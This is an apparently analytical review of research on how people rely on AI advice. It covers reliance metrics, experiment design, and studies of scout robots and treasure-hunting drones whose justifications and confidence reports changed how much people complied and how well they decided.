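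Fok and Weld call the first standard outcome-graded reliance and argue against it. They imagine a system that gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same response to that advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow advice when she can expect the adviser to do better than she would.

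The two standards can also disagree the other way. Suppose the robot moves to the town where only 2% of buildings are dangerous, but still calculates the risk as if 30% were. After an alarm it recommends gear, but the true chance of danger is only about 16%, so going in without it is the better choice. The advice is wrong on the evidence even at the few buildings where the gear saves someone.

Strategy-graded reliance requires an expectation, and Fok and Weld ask whether it should be based on the adviser's past record, the details of the case, the recommendation itself or the explanation. For a person at a door, it also depends on whose evidence is counted. Advice can be right given everything the robot has observed but wrong once the person's observations are added. A study therefore has to state whether its benchmark is the true state, the robot's evidence or the combined evidence.

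Researchers can still compare groups by outcomes if they assign people to explanations at random and everyone visits the same buildings, because bad luck then affects all the groups equally. But the over-reliance rate can make a bad strategy look good. Someone who ignores every alarm and never wears gear rejects the robot's advice at all seven false alarms, so her over-reliance rate is 30%, compared with 100% for someone who follows every recommendation. Her under-reliance rate is also only 30%, because she rejects the advice at 27 of the 90 buildings where it is right. By these two rates, she seems to tell good advice from bad better than chance. With the time losses from the previous section, though, she loses 5,400 seconds to injuries over a hundred buildings, while someone who follows every recommendation loses 1,900 to gear and injuries together.

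### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

The rates are misleading in that example because they treat all errors as equally serious. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures reliance by its effect on the expected payoff. The framework is also meant to resolve a contradiction, which explanation C illustrates. People given C followed wrong advice at 19 buildings and rejected right advice at 4, so over-reliance looks like their main problem. Yet if they had followed the robot every time, they would have been right at 80 buildings instead of 77. Unless they can learn to spot its errors, they should follow it more often.

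The framework treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, one from the system and one that the person made before seeing the system's. The reliance level is the probability that she goes with the system when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final choice = system's | system's ≠ person's)

Guo and colleagues then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information correctly. In another invented example, a robot scans each of a hundred buildings twice and is right at 80, while the person's first answers are right at 68. The robot and the person disagree at 40 buildings. The robot is right at 18 of the 20 where its two scans agree, and at 8 of the 20 where they conflict. The person follows the robot at 30 of the 40, regardless of whether the scans agree. Each correct decision earns one point.

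| Quantity | Decision rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the robot, the better of the two advisers | 80 |
| Benchmark | Follow the robot when its scans agree, and the person's own answer when they conflict | 84 |
| Best score at people's reliance level | Follow the robot at 30 of the 40 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 82 |
| People's actual score | Follow the robot at 30 of the 40, regardless of the scans | 77 |

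The 7-point gap between the benchmark and the actual score has two parts. Reliance loss is the 2 points, from 84 to 82, that people lose by following the robot in 75% of disagreements when the ideal is 50%. Discrimination loss is the 5 points, from 82 to 77, that they lose by following it at the wrong buildings. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is 4 points here, to get 0.5 and 1.25.

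If people cut their reliance on the robot to 50% but still ignored the scans, their score would fall to 74, so persuading them to follow the robot less would not necessarily gain them 2 points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had improved their answers when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis showed that people relied on the system slightly too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the system on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, showing people the system's accuracy or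 a heatmap of important words led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. The benchmark in that experiment was barely above the system's score alone, so even an ideal person could have added almost nothing.

The framework requires an experiment in which the person has her own answer before she sees the advice, considers the advice before deciding, and then chooses one of the two recommendations. The last condition rules out compromises like the neighbouring squares on the sepsis grid. Researchers must also estimate the benchmark, and the estimate can rely on hindsight. If every case is different, the data contain only one outcome for each set of facts, so an ideal decision-maker computed from those data is in effect given the outcome of every case in advance. Guo and colleagues treat this benchmark as an upper bound and use it for their main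 results. They also computed a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions.

Under partial observability, an explanation can give even an ideal decision-maker new information. This contradicts a more basic assumption made by Guo and colleagues, that an explanation adds nothing for her because it depends only on the advice and on facts about the case that she can already see. Their assumption is reasonable for hotel reviews, where the whole text is on the screen. At the door, the scans are hidden unless the robot reports them. Without that report, an ideal person can do no better than follow the robot every time, which scores 80. With it, she can score 84. An explanation can therefore raise the benchmark as well as people's scores, so researchers have to compute a separate benchmark for each explanation. Comparing the normalised losses would be misleading,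 and in this case impossible, because without the report the distance from baseline to benchmark is zero.

### Should people answer before they see the advice?

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty asked for an initial answer in at least part of the experiment, and four showed the advice from the start. An initial answer lets researchers distinguish people who were swayed by bad advice from people who would have made the same mistake alone. It also lets them calculate two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to right advice after starting with a wrong answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. Neither measure includes cases in which the first answer matches the advice, and *Biased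 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from those cases.

Measuring reliance only where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice can discard a lot of data when the state is hidden. In the scout robot's town, danger is common enough that a sensible person's first answer at every door is to wear protective gear. She therefore already agrees with every alarm, and her reliance on the robot can be measured only when it reports no danger.

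Asking people to answer before they see advice can also change how they use it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) warns that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort into their own decision. In Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, answering first brought people closer to the ideal level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image-labelling experiment, where people who answered first followed a more suitable share of the advice but made fewer correct decisions. A scout waiting outside a building might never form a separate answer, so an experiment that requires one may not predict what she would do.

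### How much agreement would happen anyway?

Someone who ignored the scout robot and never wore gear would still agree with it at the 66 buildings where the reading was clear, giving her a compliance rate of 66%. Someone who ignored it and always wore gear would have a rate of 34%. A control group that gets no advice shows how often people's choices would match the recommendations anyway, and so how much of the compliance the advice produced.

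People can also outperform the AI by luck alone. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten decisions with seven right recommendations, of which a person follows seven at random. She does better than the AI if at least six of the seven she follows are right. This is true of 22 of the 120 ways to pick seven recommendations from ten, so she has an 18% chance of outperforming the AI without any ability to judge its advice. Longer experiments don't always remove the problem. If the advice is right 60% of the time and a person follows a random 95% of it over a hundred decisions, her chance of outperforming the AI is 31%.

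### When the advice is never wrong

Over-reliance cannot be measured if the advice contains no errors, because every act of compliance is then correct and the more persuasive explanation always looks better. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an online experiment in which this was the case for some participants, who worked with a scout robot that was never wrong. The others worked with a robot that was wrong 20% of the time.

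Researchers can instead plant errors at chosen points. In another experiment that Gurney and colleagues describe, the robot made the same five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless, in the same order for everyone who searched the 45 buildings. Planted errors make it easy to compare people, but with only five per person, one decision changes someone's over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points. Adding participants makes the averages steadier but adds no new kinds of mistake, so the results may depend on something peculiar to those five buildings.

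The source of the errors matters too. If the robot errs only because its sensor is noisy, and its explanation only restates the reading, a person outside cannot tell a false alarm from a true one. The experiment would then not test whether the explanation helps people recognise errors they could have recognised.

### The same people or different people?

In both of those online experiments, each person received only one kind of explanation. A third experiment took the other approach. Fifty-three cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point each completed eight missions of 15 buildings with eight different robots, which varied in whether they explained their confidence, whether they acknowledged mistakes and whether they looked like a dog. (A later section applies the formulas above to this experiment.)

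Comparing each participant with themselves removes differences in how cautious or trusting people are, so a study needs fewer participants. But experience carries over from one robot to the next. A cadet whose first robot sent her into a dangerous building may doubt the second, and one who has learned from an explanation how the sensors fail can use that knowledge after the explanations stop. The robots came in random order, so none had a systematic advantage, but Gurney and colleagues note that the order may still have mattered and that they had too few data to check.

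### What predicts compliance?

Two groups may differ partly because of the people in them, and researchers often try to account for this with a questionnaire about trust. Gurney and colleagues tested a popular one, the Disposition to Trust Inventory, against people's own first decisions. The inventory was developed for online shopping, and its 12 items are general statements such as "most folks keep their promises".

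| Experiment | People analysed | Later compliance if the person followed the first recommendation | Later compliance per extra point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 24 buildings | 198 | 8.6 points higher | No significant difference |
| Cadets, 120 buildings | 49 | 4.3 points higher | No significant difference |
| Online, 45 buildings | 148 | 11.5 points higher | 5.2 points lower |

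The first decision predicted later compliance in all three experiments. The questionnaire did not predict the first decision in any of them, and it predicted later compliance in only one, where people who described themselves as more trusting complied less. In the 45-building experiment, the decision just after the robot's first mistake was a stronger predictor than the first decision. People who followed the robot at that point complied 19 points more often over the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not. However, the cadets' compliance over their whole first mission did not predict their compliance in the other seven.

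These results measure how much people complied, not whether they complied at the right times. Gurney and colleagues point out that the robots were usually right, so people who complied more also tended to succeed more, and early compliance would have predicted success for that reason alone. Using the first decision to adjust for differences between people can also mislead, because participants had already seen the first explanation when they made it. If the explanation made them more compliant from the start, adjusting for that decision would hide part of its effect. It would be safer to measure compliance at a few buildings before any explanations begin.

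The questionnaire measures trust in people generally. Asking participants how much they trust this particular robot might work better, but it would still not separate good compliance from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since someone short of time may follow advice she doubts. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system because it agrees with them. Self-reports are useful for learning how people experienced an explanation, and most of the experiments in that review collected them alongside measures of behaviour.

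### Isolating the effect of an explanation

To find out what an explanation does, an experiment has to independently vary the type of explanation, the quality of the advice and what the person can see for herself. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) recommends including a group that gets no explanation. In the example of the scout robot at the door, a second group could hear a comparison of expected outcomes, and a third could hear what the sensors detected.

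The wrong advice should be wrong given the evidence. For example, after one alarm and one clear reading, the chance of danger is 30%, so the person should wear gear. A faulty robot that puts the chance at 10% would tell her to go in without it. If the robot justified this by comparing outcomes, it would say that skipping the gear saves 22 seconds on average. That figure comes from the same faulty estimate and makes the bad advice sound better. If the robot instead reported that one of its two scans had sounded the alarm, she would have a reason to hesitate. At half of the buildings, the person could also see some evidence for herself, such as a warning notice on the door.

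Each account of how an explanation works predicts a different pattern of compliance, relative to the group that gets no explanation:

| What the explanation does | Right advice | Wrong advice, nothing to see | Wrong advice, visible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades people to comply | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Reveals that the robot's evidence is weak | Rises or stays the same | Falls | Falls |
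| Helps people make use of what they can see | Rises or stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

If the experiment left out the wrong advice, all three patterns could look like the first column. If it left out the warning sign, the researchers could not tell whether an explanation helps people use their own observations or does nothing for them when the advice is wrong.

Each person should get only one type of explanation, so that one type doesn't affect responses to another. Each should receive both right and wrong advice, with and without signs, in random order. Signs should sometimes appear at safe buildings too, or people could obey the signs and ignore the robot. Kenny and colleagues' score for a recommendation equals the benefit of following it if the person does so, and zero otherwise. This fits the design if the benefit can be negative. Following the robot after a single alarm saves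 103 seconds on average, while following its faulty advice to skip the gear adds 14. An explanation that raised compliance equally in both situations would still save time overall if right advice were common enough, so researchers should report separate scores for right and wrong advice.

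## Do people follow advice more when it comes with a counterfactual justification?

In the most direct test so far, people followed the advice of a team of drones on 83% of turns when the drones justified changes of route by comparing expected results, and on 71% when they gave no justification. But most of that gain probably came on turns when no justification was on the screen. Luebbers and colleagues ran the test with the treasure hunt for which they had designed their timing rule. *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers and Hayes, 2024) traces the idea to an earlier minesweeping game, in which sudden changes of advice had confused and frustrated players.

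### The treasure hunt

Each player searched a maze of 18 by 27 squares for 25 buried treasures. A round lasted 60 turns, and on each turn the player could move to a neighbouring square or dig where she stood. Meanwhile, drones flew over the maze, several squares at a time, with noisy treasure detectors. The system used their readings to update the probability of treasure at every square. It then drew a green line to where it recommended digging, marked the end with an orange X, and gave the player's next move in words, though she could ignore this advice.

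Apart from the drones, the player had almost no information about where to dig. Treasure lay under about 5% of the squares, so someone who ignored the drones and alternated between moving and digging would make 30 digs in a round and find one or two treasures.

Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into five groups. Four groups received different justifications and the fifth received none. Everyone played a tutorial and then two rounds. The researchers dropped 13 people who found no treasure or repeatedly sat idle, which left 91, with 17 to 19 in each group. Dropping people for finding nothing is slightly risky, because players who ignored the drones were more likely to find nothing, and the paper does not report which groups the 13 came from.

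### Four ways to justify a new route

A policy-based justification compared the expected results of the new path and the old one. An environment-based justification showed how the odds of finding treasure had changed. Each had a local version about the next step in the search and a global version about the whole game.

Suppose the drones have been recommending square A, which is six moves away and has an estimated 50% chance of holding treasure. A drone then flies over A, and the estimate falls to 20%. Square B is four moves away and its estimate is still 30%, so the drones now recommend B. Digging takes one turn at either square, and the player has 35 turns left. For simplicity, assume that after her first dig she finds treasure at B's rate, an average of 0.3 treasures every five turns.

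| Justification | What the player saw | In this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, global | A sentence comparing the total treasures to expect on the new path and the old | 2.1 treasures against 1.9 |
| Policy-based, local | A sentence comparing the average number of moves needed to find a treasure | 17 moves against 20 |
| Environment-based, global | A map of the maze, shaded from white to red by the chance of treasure, with percentages at the old and new destinations | The whole map, with A falling from 50% to 20% and B staying at 30% |
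| Environment-based, local | The same percentages and shading at the two destinations only | A falling from 50% to 20%, B staying at 30% |

Both environment-based displays switched between the old and new odds every 1.5 seconds. All four groups with justifications also saw the old path in grey next to the new one. The group without justifications saw neither, so the grey path could partly explain any difference from that group.

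Luebbers and colleagues call all four justifications counterfactual, but none states what would have reversed the advice. In the example, such a statement would be "Had the chance at A stayed above 42%, I would have kept you on the old path." The environment-based displays come closest, since they show the odds that supported the old advice. But a player who sees A fall from 50% to 20% cannot tell that a fall to 45% would not have changed the advice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reserves the word "counterfactual" for hypothetical questions about something that was not done. By that usage, the treasure hunt tested contrastive justifications, which compare the recommendation with an alternative.

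The global sentence also contained a less reliable number, and players had no way to know that. Luebbers and colleagues could estimate the moves to the next treasure fairly well because the estimate covered only a short stretch of the game. For the total number of treasures in the global sentence, they used a rough formula that combined the odds on the recommended route with the entropy of the map, a measure of the overall uncertainty remaining.

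### What the players did

Luebbers and colleagues expected the main difference to be between policy-based and environment-based justifications, so they pooled the local and global versions of each. They measured compliance as the share of moves that matched the system's recommendation. For the group without justifications, they ran the same timing rule in the background and recorded what players did on the turns when it would have triggered a justification.

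| Measure | Policy-based | Environment-based | None | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all turns | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% | Policy-based higher than both |
| Compliance, justified turns | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% | Policy-based higher than environment-based |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 | Policy-based higher than both |
| Seconds per move, all turns | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 | Policy-based faster than both |
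| Seconds per move, justified turns | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 | Environment-based slower than both |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 | Environment-based higher than policy-based |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 | Environment-based higher than policy-based |
| Interpretability (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – | Environment-based higher than policy-based |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.53 | 3.85 | 4.24 | None |

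Players with policy-based justifications found 41% more treasure than players without any justifications. Their compliance was 12.6 points higher. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gain is probably real but could be as small as 3 points or as large as 22.

Environment-based justifications did not significantly change compliance, treasures, trust or perceived intelligence compared with no justification. Their only apparent effect was to slow people down on the turns when the display appeared, and that result was borderline (p = 0.050).

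With the five groups kept apart, the evidence is thinner. Only the global policy-based group complied significantly more than the group without justifications, at 84.7%. The local policy-based group's 81.5% was not significantly higher, though that group did find significantly more treasure. The local and global versions of the same kind never differed significantly on any measure. (The paper lists 18 players in the local policy-based group and 17 in the local environment-based group, but its pooled averages fit only if those two numbers are the other way round.)

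### Did people give way when the route changed?

On the turns when the timing rule called for a justification, players followed the new advice 55.5% of the time if they received policy-based justifications and 48.5% of the time if they received none. The difference of 7 points was not statistically significant. Based on the test statistics, the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 17. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether seeing a justification made players more likely to accept a new route on that turn.

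The overall gain must then have come largely from turns without a justification. Suppose justifications appeared on 5 of 21 turns, as in the videos that Luebbers and colleagues showed to graduate students. Compliance on the other turns would then have been about 92% among people given policy-based justifications, 82% among those given environment-based ones and 77% among those given none. Those turns would account for nearly nine-tenths of the policy-based groups' advantage over people given no justifications. The exact figures depend on the assumed frequency. But if justified turns were about equally common in each group, the gap on the other turns must have been larger than the overall gap of 12.6 points, because the gap on justified turns was smaller.

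One possible explanation is that players complied a move late. A player who moves every second or two may take another step along her own path before she notices the justification. The researchers would count that as a refusal, followed by compliance on turns with no justification. The repeated comparisons may instead have convinced players that following the drones helped, so they kept closer to the green line throughout the game. The policy-based groups may also have started with more compliant people, since the comparison group had only 19 players and nobody measured compliance before the first justification. The turn-by-turn records could help distinguish these explanations. If players complied late, the increase in compliance should be concentrated in the move or two after each justification. If the groups differed from the start, the difference should appear before the first justification.

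Even a compliant move on a justified turn did not always mean that the player had changed her mind, because the new path and the old one can begin with the same step. The timing rule could also trigger a justification when only the expected reward had changed, and nobody asked the players where they meant to go.

*Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's intentions directly. Participants spent 30 minutes learning to run a simulated nuclear power plant without knowing its goals or rules. At each step they chose an action, could ask an expert adviser what it would do and why, and then kept their choice or switched. The adviser was a computer for some people and iCub, a humanoid robot, for others. Half of each group heard the most important factors behind the advice. The other half heard a contrastive explanation, which gave a factor that separated the adviser's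 action from the one they had chosen.

When people asked why and heard a contrastive explanation, they switched from their own choice to the adviser's on 65% of steps with the robot and 47% with the computer. Matarese and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations made the robot more persuasive, but these figures compare two advisers. To show that the contrast mattered, the study would have to find that people switched more often after contrastive explanations than after ordinary ones from the same adviser, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two. The computer sessions also took place in Germany and the robot sessions in Italy, with about 11 people for each combination of adviser and explanation. All the plant's readings were on the screen, so people could see the facts but did not know the rules.

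### Fast and deliberate thinking

Luebbers and colleagues interpret their results using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people passively accept a policy-based justification because it gives them little to question, whereas an environment-based one gives them something to analyse, so they think harder and comply less. Their evidence is that players took 1.70 seconds per move on turns with a policy-based justification and 2.93 seconds on turns with an environment-based one.

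The display itself could account for the extra time. It switched between old and new odds every 1.5 seconds, so anyone who wanted to see both had to wait. Players also spent less time per move with the map of the whole maze (2.49 seconds) than with the percentages for the two destinations (3.39 seconds), though the difference was not significant. If they had been analysing the odds, one might expect the whole map to take longer.

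A lasting habit of deliberate thought should also have slowed players down on turns without the display. Assuming justifications again appeared on 5 of every 21 turns, players in the environment-based groups took about 1.8 seconds on each of the other turns, compared with about 1.9 seconds for players without justifications.

The policy-based times are odd for a different reason. The global sentence is 22 words long and takes over five seconds to read at an ordinary four words a second. Players who saw it moved in 1.74 seconds on average, so they can't have read it in full very often. The wording never changed, so after the first few times they may have looked only at the two numbers, or stopped looking at all. Glancing at the numbers and taking the larger would fit the idea of fast thinking quite well, but ignoring the sentence would not.

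Compliance may also have caused the speed, rather than the reverse. Following a green line takes less time than planning a route, so a group that complied more would probably have moved faster, whatever its reason for complying.

The power plant experiment gives another reason not to treat fast decisions as a sign of shallow thinking. When the adviser was a computer, people who heard contrastive explanations decided faster than people who heard ordinary ones, both during training and in the test that followed, but they understood the plant no better. Another 11 people learned the task with no adviser. They decided faster than the people with advisers, even on steps where those people asked nothing, and they scored higher on the final knowledge test than three of the four advised groups. They had also damaged the plant more often while learning, and Matarese and colleagues think this exploration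 is why they learned more.

People who think deliberately about advice should make better decisions about when to depart from it, and the treasure hunt offers one hint of this. Players who saw the whole map of odds complied at almost the same rate as players who got no justification (70.7% and 70.5%), but they found 7.0 treasures compared with 6.3. The map may have helped them choose which advice to ignore. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a larger experiment would be needed to find out.

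### Why following the drones paid off

Across the 91 players, compliance and treasures found had a correlation of 0.77, so differences in compliance account for about 59% of the variation in treasures found. Luebbers and colleagues attribute the correlation to good advice, and that probably explains most of it. Some of it may be due to attention, since careless players would both follow the advice less and find less treasure.

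Some of the recommended squares were empty, but players could not tell which, so they could beat the drones only by luck. Like the study with the scout robot that was never wrong, this experiment gave people no reason to reject any of the advice, so it could not measure over-reliance.

Luebbers and colleagues write that players would probably have done significantly worse with incompetent drones because of over-reliance, and that policy-based justifications could encourage it. This prediction is reasonable, but they have no data on it. Luebbers and Hayes add that compliance and performance go together in this task but not in every task. In his doctoral thesis, *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), Luebbers writes that the results hint at ways to justify advice from less competent robots, but he leaves this to future work.

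One remedy would be to include some wrong suggestions on purpose. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes navigation experiments in which wrong suggestions always pointed in the opposite direction to the right one. Participants knew this, so anyone who spotted an error could still take the best route. In the treasure hunt, researchers could have the drones sometimes send a player back to a square she had already dug up. She would have a good reason to refuse, and researchers could see whether a sentence about expected treasure persuaded her to go anyway.

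### Why did people trust the more persuasive drones less?

The players who complied most gave the drones the lowest ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.05 after policy-based justifications and 5.03 after environment-based ones. The ratings come from 80 of the 91 players, because Luebbers and colleagues removed 5 who failed attention checks and 6 whose answers looked like random clicking.

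Luebbers and colleagues had predicted that people would trust environment-based justifications more because they reveal the reasons for the advice. That can explain only part of the result, because players without justifications saw no reasons, yet their average trust score was 4.87, close to the environment-based score. If anything, policy-based justifications seem to have lowered trust more than environment-based ones raised it, although neither group differed significantly from the players without justifications.

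A more likely cause, at least for the local sentence, is that it made a forecast the player could check. If she reads that the new path will take 4 moves to find a treasure, follows it, and finds nothing, the drones look unreliable. A figure of 30% at the same square would have prepared her to find nothing. The global sentence is harder to check, but it also gave an expected total that could keep changing as the drones learned more. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a study could add a range to the forecast, such as "between 2 and 15 moves", and see whether trust recovers.

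People complied despite low trust, perhaps because they could not switch to other drones or search the maze better by themselves. In a longer job, people who distrust a system may stop consulting it or ask for a replacement, but a two-round game is too short to show whether they would.

It would also be wrong to conclude that comparing options lowers trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* found some evidence that people trusted a system more, felt they understood it better and were more confident that it was right when its answers addressed the alternative they had in mind. Those answers gave the system's beliefs and preferences as reasons. The policy-based sentences compared two totals and gave no reasons, which may matter more than the comparison. (In some situations, a full explanation without the contrast did worse than no explanation.)

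### Five cents a treasure

Players earned $3 for taking part and 5 cents for each treasure. The policy-based groups found 2.6 more treasures than the group without justifications, worth about 13 cents. People on Mechanical Turk are paid by the task, so they also gain by finishing quickly. At the average speeds in the table, a player with policy-based justifications finished the 120 turns about a minute sooner than a player without any. Following the green line was both the easiest way to get through the game and the best way to play it.

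In the treasure hunt, nobody could get hurt, and a wasted dig used up one turn. Someone at the scout robot's door might read the justification carefully and ask for the evidence behind it, or she might be frightened or rushed and follow the robot's recommendation. We can't tell from the treasure hunt which is more likely.

The players also had no knowledge of their own with which to question the drones' advice. When they resisted a new route, they were mostly sticking to the system's previous advice, perhaps because they had already walked part of the way. A doctor or pilot who resists a recommendation may have seen something that the system has not. A counterfactual justification that overcomes a player's reluctance to turn round in a maze might not persuade a doctor or pilot, or it might lead them to drop a well-founded objection.

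### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. A 2025 workshop talk, *Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, covered the same line of research, but its abstract describes no new experiment on justifications.

Much of the newer work on explanations from robots measures what people think of the explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) had 12 people compare three ways for a robot to explain how it avoids obstacles. They were more satisfied with moderately frequent explanations than with very frequent ones (3.74 versus 3.26). Webb and colleagues tracked trust in the firefighting game with the reluctant robot. Studies like these can guide the design of explanations that people like, but in the treasure hunt run by Luebbers and colleagues,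 people liked environment-based justifications best and followed advice more when it came with a different kind.

The ranking may also hold only for the game. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) reports that people advised by a robot on protective gear complied more and made more correct decisions when the robot explained both how it had decided and what it had learned from its mistakes.

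## Does showing the system's evidence and confidence improve decisions?

A system can justify its advice by reporting what its sensors detected or its confidence level, and let the person work out what follows. Either report takes less computation than a counterfactual, because the system already has this information and need not search for a change that would reverse the advice. A counterfactual is therefore worth the extra computation only if people decide better with it than with a plain report. The best evidence on plain reports comes from the scout robot experiments, which, unlike the treasure hunt, included wrong advice that people should have rejected.

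### From a POMDP to a sentence

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) lists the scout robot's sentence templates, one for each part of its model. The robot fills in the blanks as it operates.

| Part of the POMDP | What the robot reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Its recommendation | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
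| State | Its belief about the building | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of an outcome | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Observation | A sensor reading | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation probabilities | How often a sensor fails | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
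| Reward | The effect on a goal | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

(NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical.) To find the chance of injury, the robot weights each possible state by its belief:

P(injury) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(injury | s, no gear)

In the examples, the office has a 67% chance of being safe, so it has a 33% chance of being dangerous. Danger always injures an unprotected person in this task, so the chance of injury is also 33%. If danger injured only half of unprotected people, the robot would report about 17%. The robot calculates a sensor's failure rate by adding the probabilities of every reading other than "gunmen" when gunmen are present.

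The reward sentence conveys much less information. The robot computes separate expected rewards for safety and speed, but uses each result only to choose between a favourable sentence and an unfavourable one. The words "a little" are part of the template, so they would appear whether the gear added ten seconds or ten minutes.

Designers can reuse the method with any POMDP, as long as they write new wording for its actions, observations and goals. None of the sentences states what would have changed the advice.

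### A robot with a broken camera

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 online workers for three missions of eight buildings each. Putting on the gear took 30 seconds, and so did taking it off. Anyone who met danger without it died, and the team had to start the town again. Half of the participants worked with a robot that was always right, and the rest with one whose camera could not detect gunmen, so its only mistakes were calling dangerous buildings safe. When participants in either group entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right.

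Some people heard only the recommendation. Others also heard the readings from two sensors (a chemical sensor and a camera) or three (those two and a microphone), or heard the robot's confidence in its assessment. The results below are for the unreliable robot. The last two columns are estimates from the two-option formulas given earlier, using the 80% robot accuracy given in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*.

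| Explanation | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Compliance | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 79% | 56% |
| Two sensors | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 82% | 58% |
| Three sensors | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 93% | 36% |
| Confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 98% | 32% |

People who heard three readings or a confidence level succeeded in far more missions than the other two groups and made more correct decisions. Both differences were statistically significant. Compliance rose by up to 10 points, but not significantly, so a researcher who had measured only compliance could have concluded that the explanations did nothing. The estimates show two changes that partly cancel out in the compliance figure: people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. (The robot cannot have been right at exactly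 80% of 24 buildings. If it made four mistakes, for an accuracy of 83%, none of the estimates changes by more than four points.)

Mission success exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because one unprotected entry could ruin a mission while needless gear only took time. Someone who wore gear everywhere would have survived every mission without judging anything. Caution may also explain why the group without explanations seemed to tell right advice from wrong, following 79% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong. All the wrong advice was to go in without gear, so anyone who often wore gear would have rejected much of it by default. But caution cannot explain the results with three sensors or a confidence level, because those groups followed nearly all the right advice, including advice that a building was safe.

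### Why two sensors were not enough

In simplified form, the faulty robot's readings looked like this:

| What is inside | Chemical sensor | Camera | Microphone | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous | Clear | Clear | Friendly conversation | Safe (right) |
| Chemicals | Alarm | Clear | Nothing suspicious | Dangerous (right) |
| Gunmen | Clear | Clear | Suspicious conversation | Safe (wrong) |

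With only the first two sensors, the robot gives the same report for a building with gunmen as for a safe one. After one or two deaths, an attentive person might realise that the camera is broken. But she still can't tell which of the "safe" buildings have gunmen in them, so all she can do is wear protective gear in every building.

The microphone distinguishes the two cases. The robot's stated confidence that the building is safe does too, because it falls when a suspicious conversation conflicts with the camera's clear reading. The person doesn't need to know why it fell. Wang and colleagues suggest she could learn a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%.

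The comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned across all the explanations. Wang and colleagues first ran the groups with no explanation and with two sensors, found little difference in performance, and then recruited new people for the other two explanations. They also shortened the new messages by removing the advice about gear. The people who did well therefore came from a later batch. A gap of more than 40 points in mission success is hard to attribute to differences between two batches of online workers, but repeating the study with all the groups recruited together would settle the question.

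### The perfect robot, and the people who left

When the robot was always right, explanations had no significant effect on mission success, correct decisions, trust or understanding. There was little room for improvement, since people followed the robot's advice, and so decided correctly, 92.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people had no reason to study the explanations of a robot that never made mistakes. Explanations that show no benefit in a test without system errors can therefore still prevent many mistakes when the system begins to fail.

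The researchers excluded 18 people who skipped survey questions or left the simulation, leaving a sample of 202. All 18 were in the groups that received explanations. Those groups included about 160 of the 220 recruits, so chance alone would produce this pattern only about once in 400 times. Perhaps the longer messages tired people out. If those who struggled were the most likely to leave, the explanations would look more helpful than they were.

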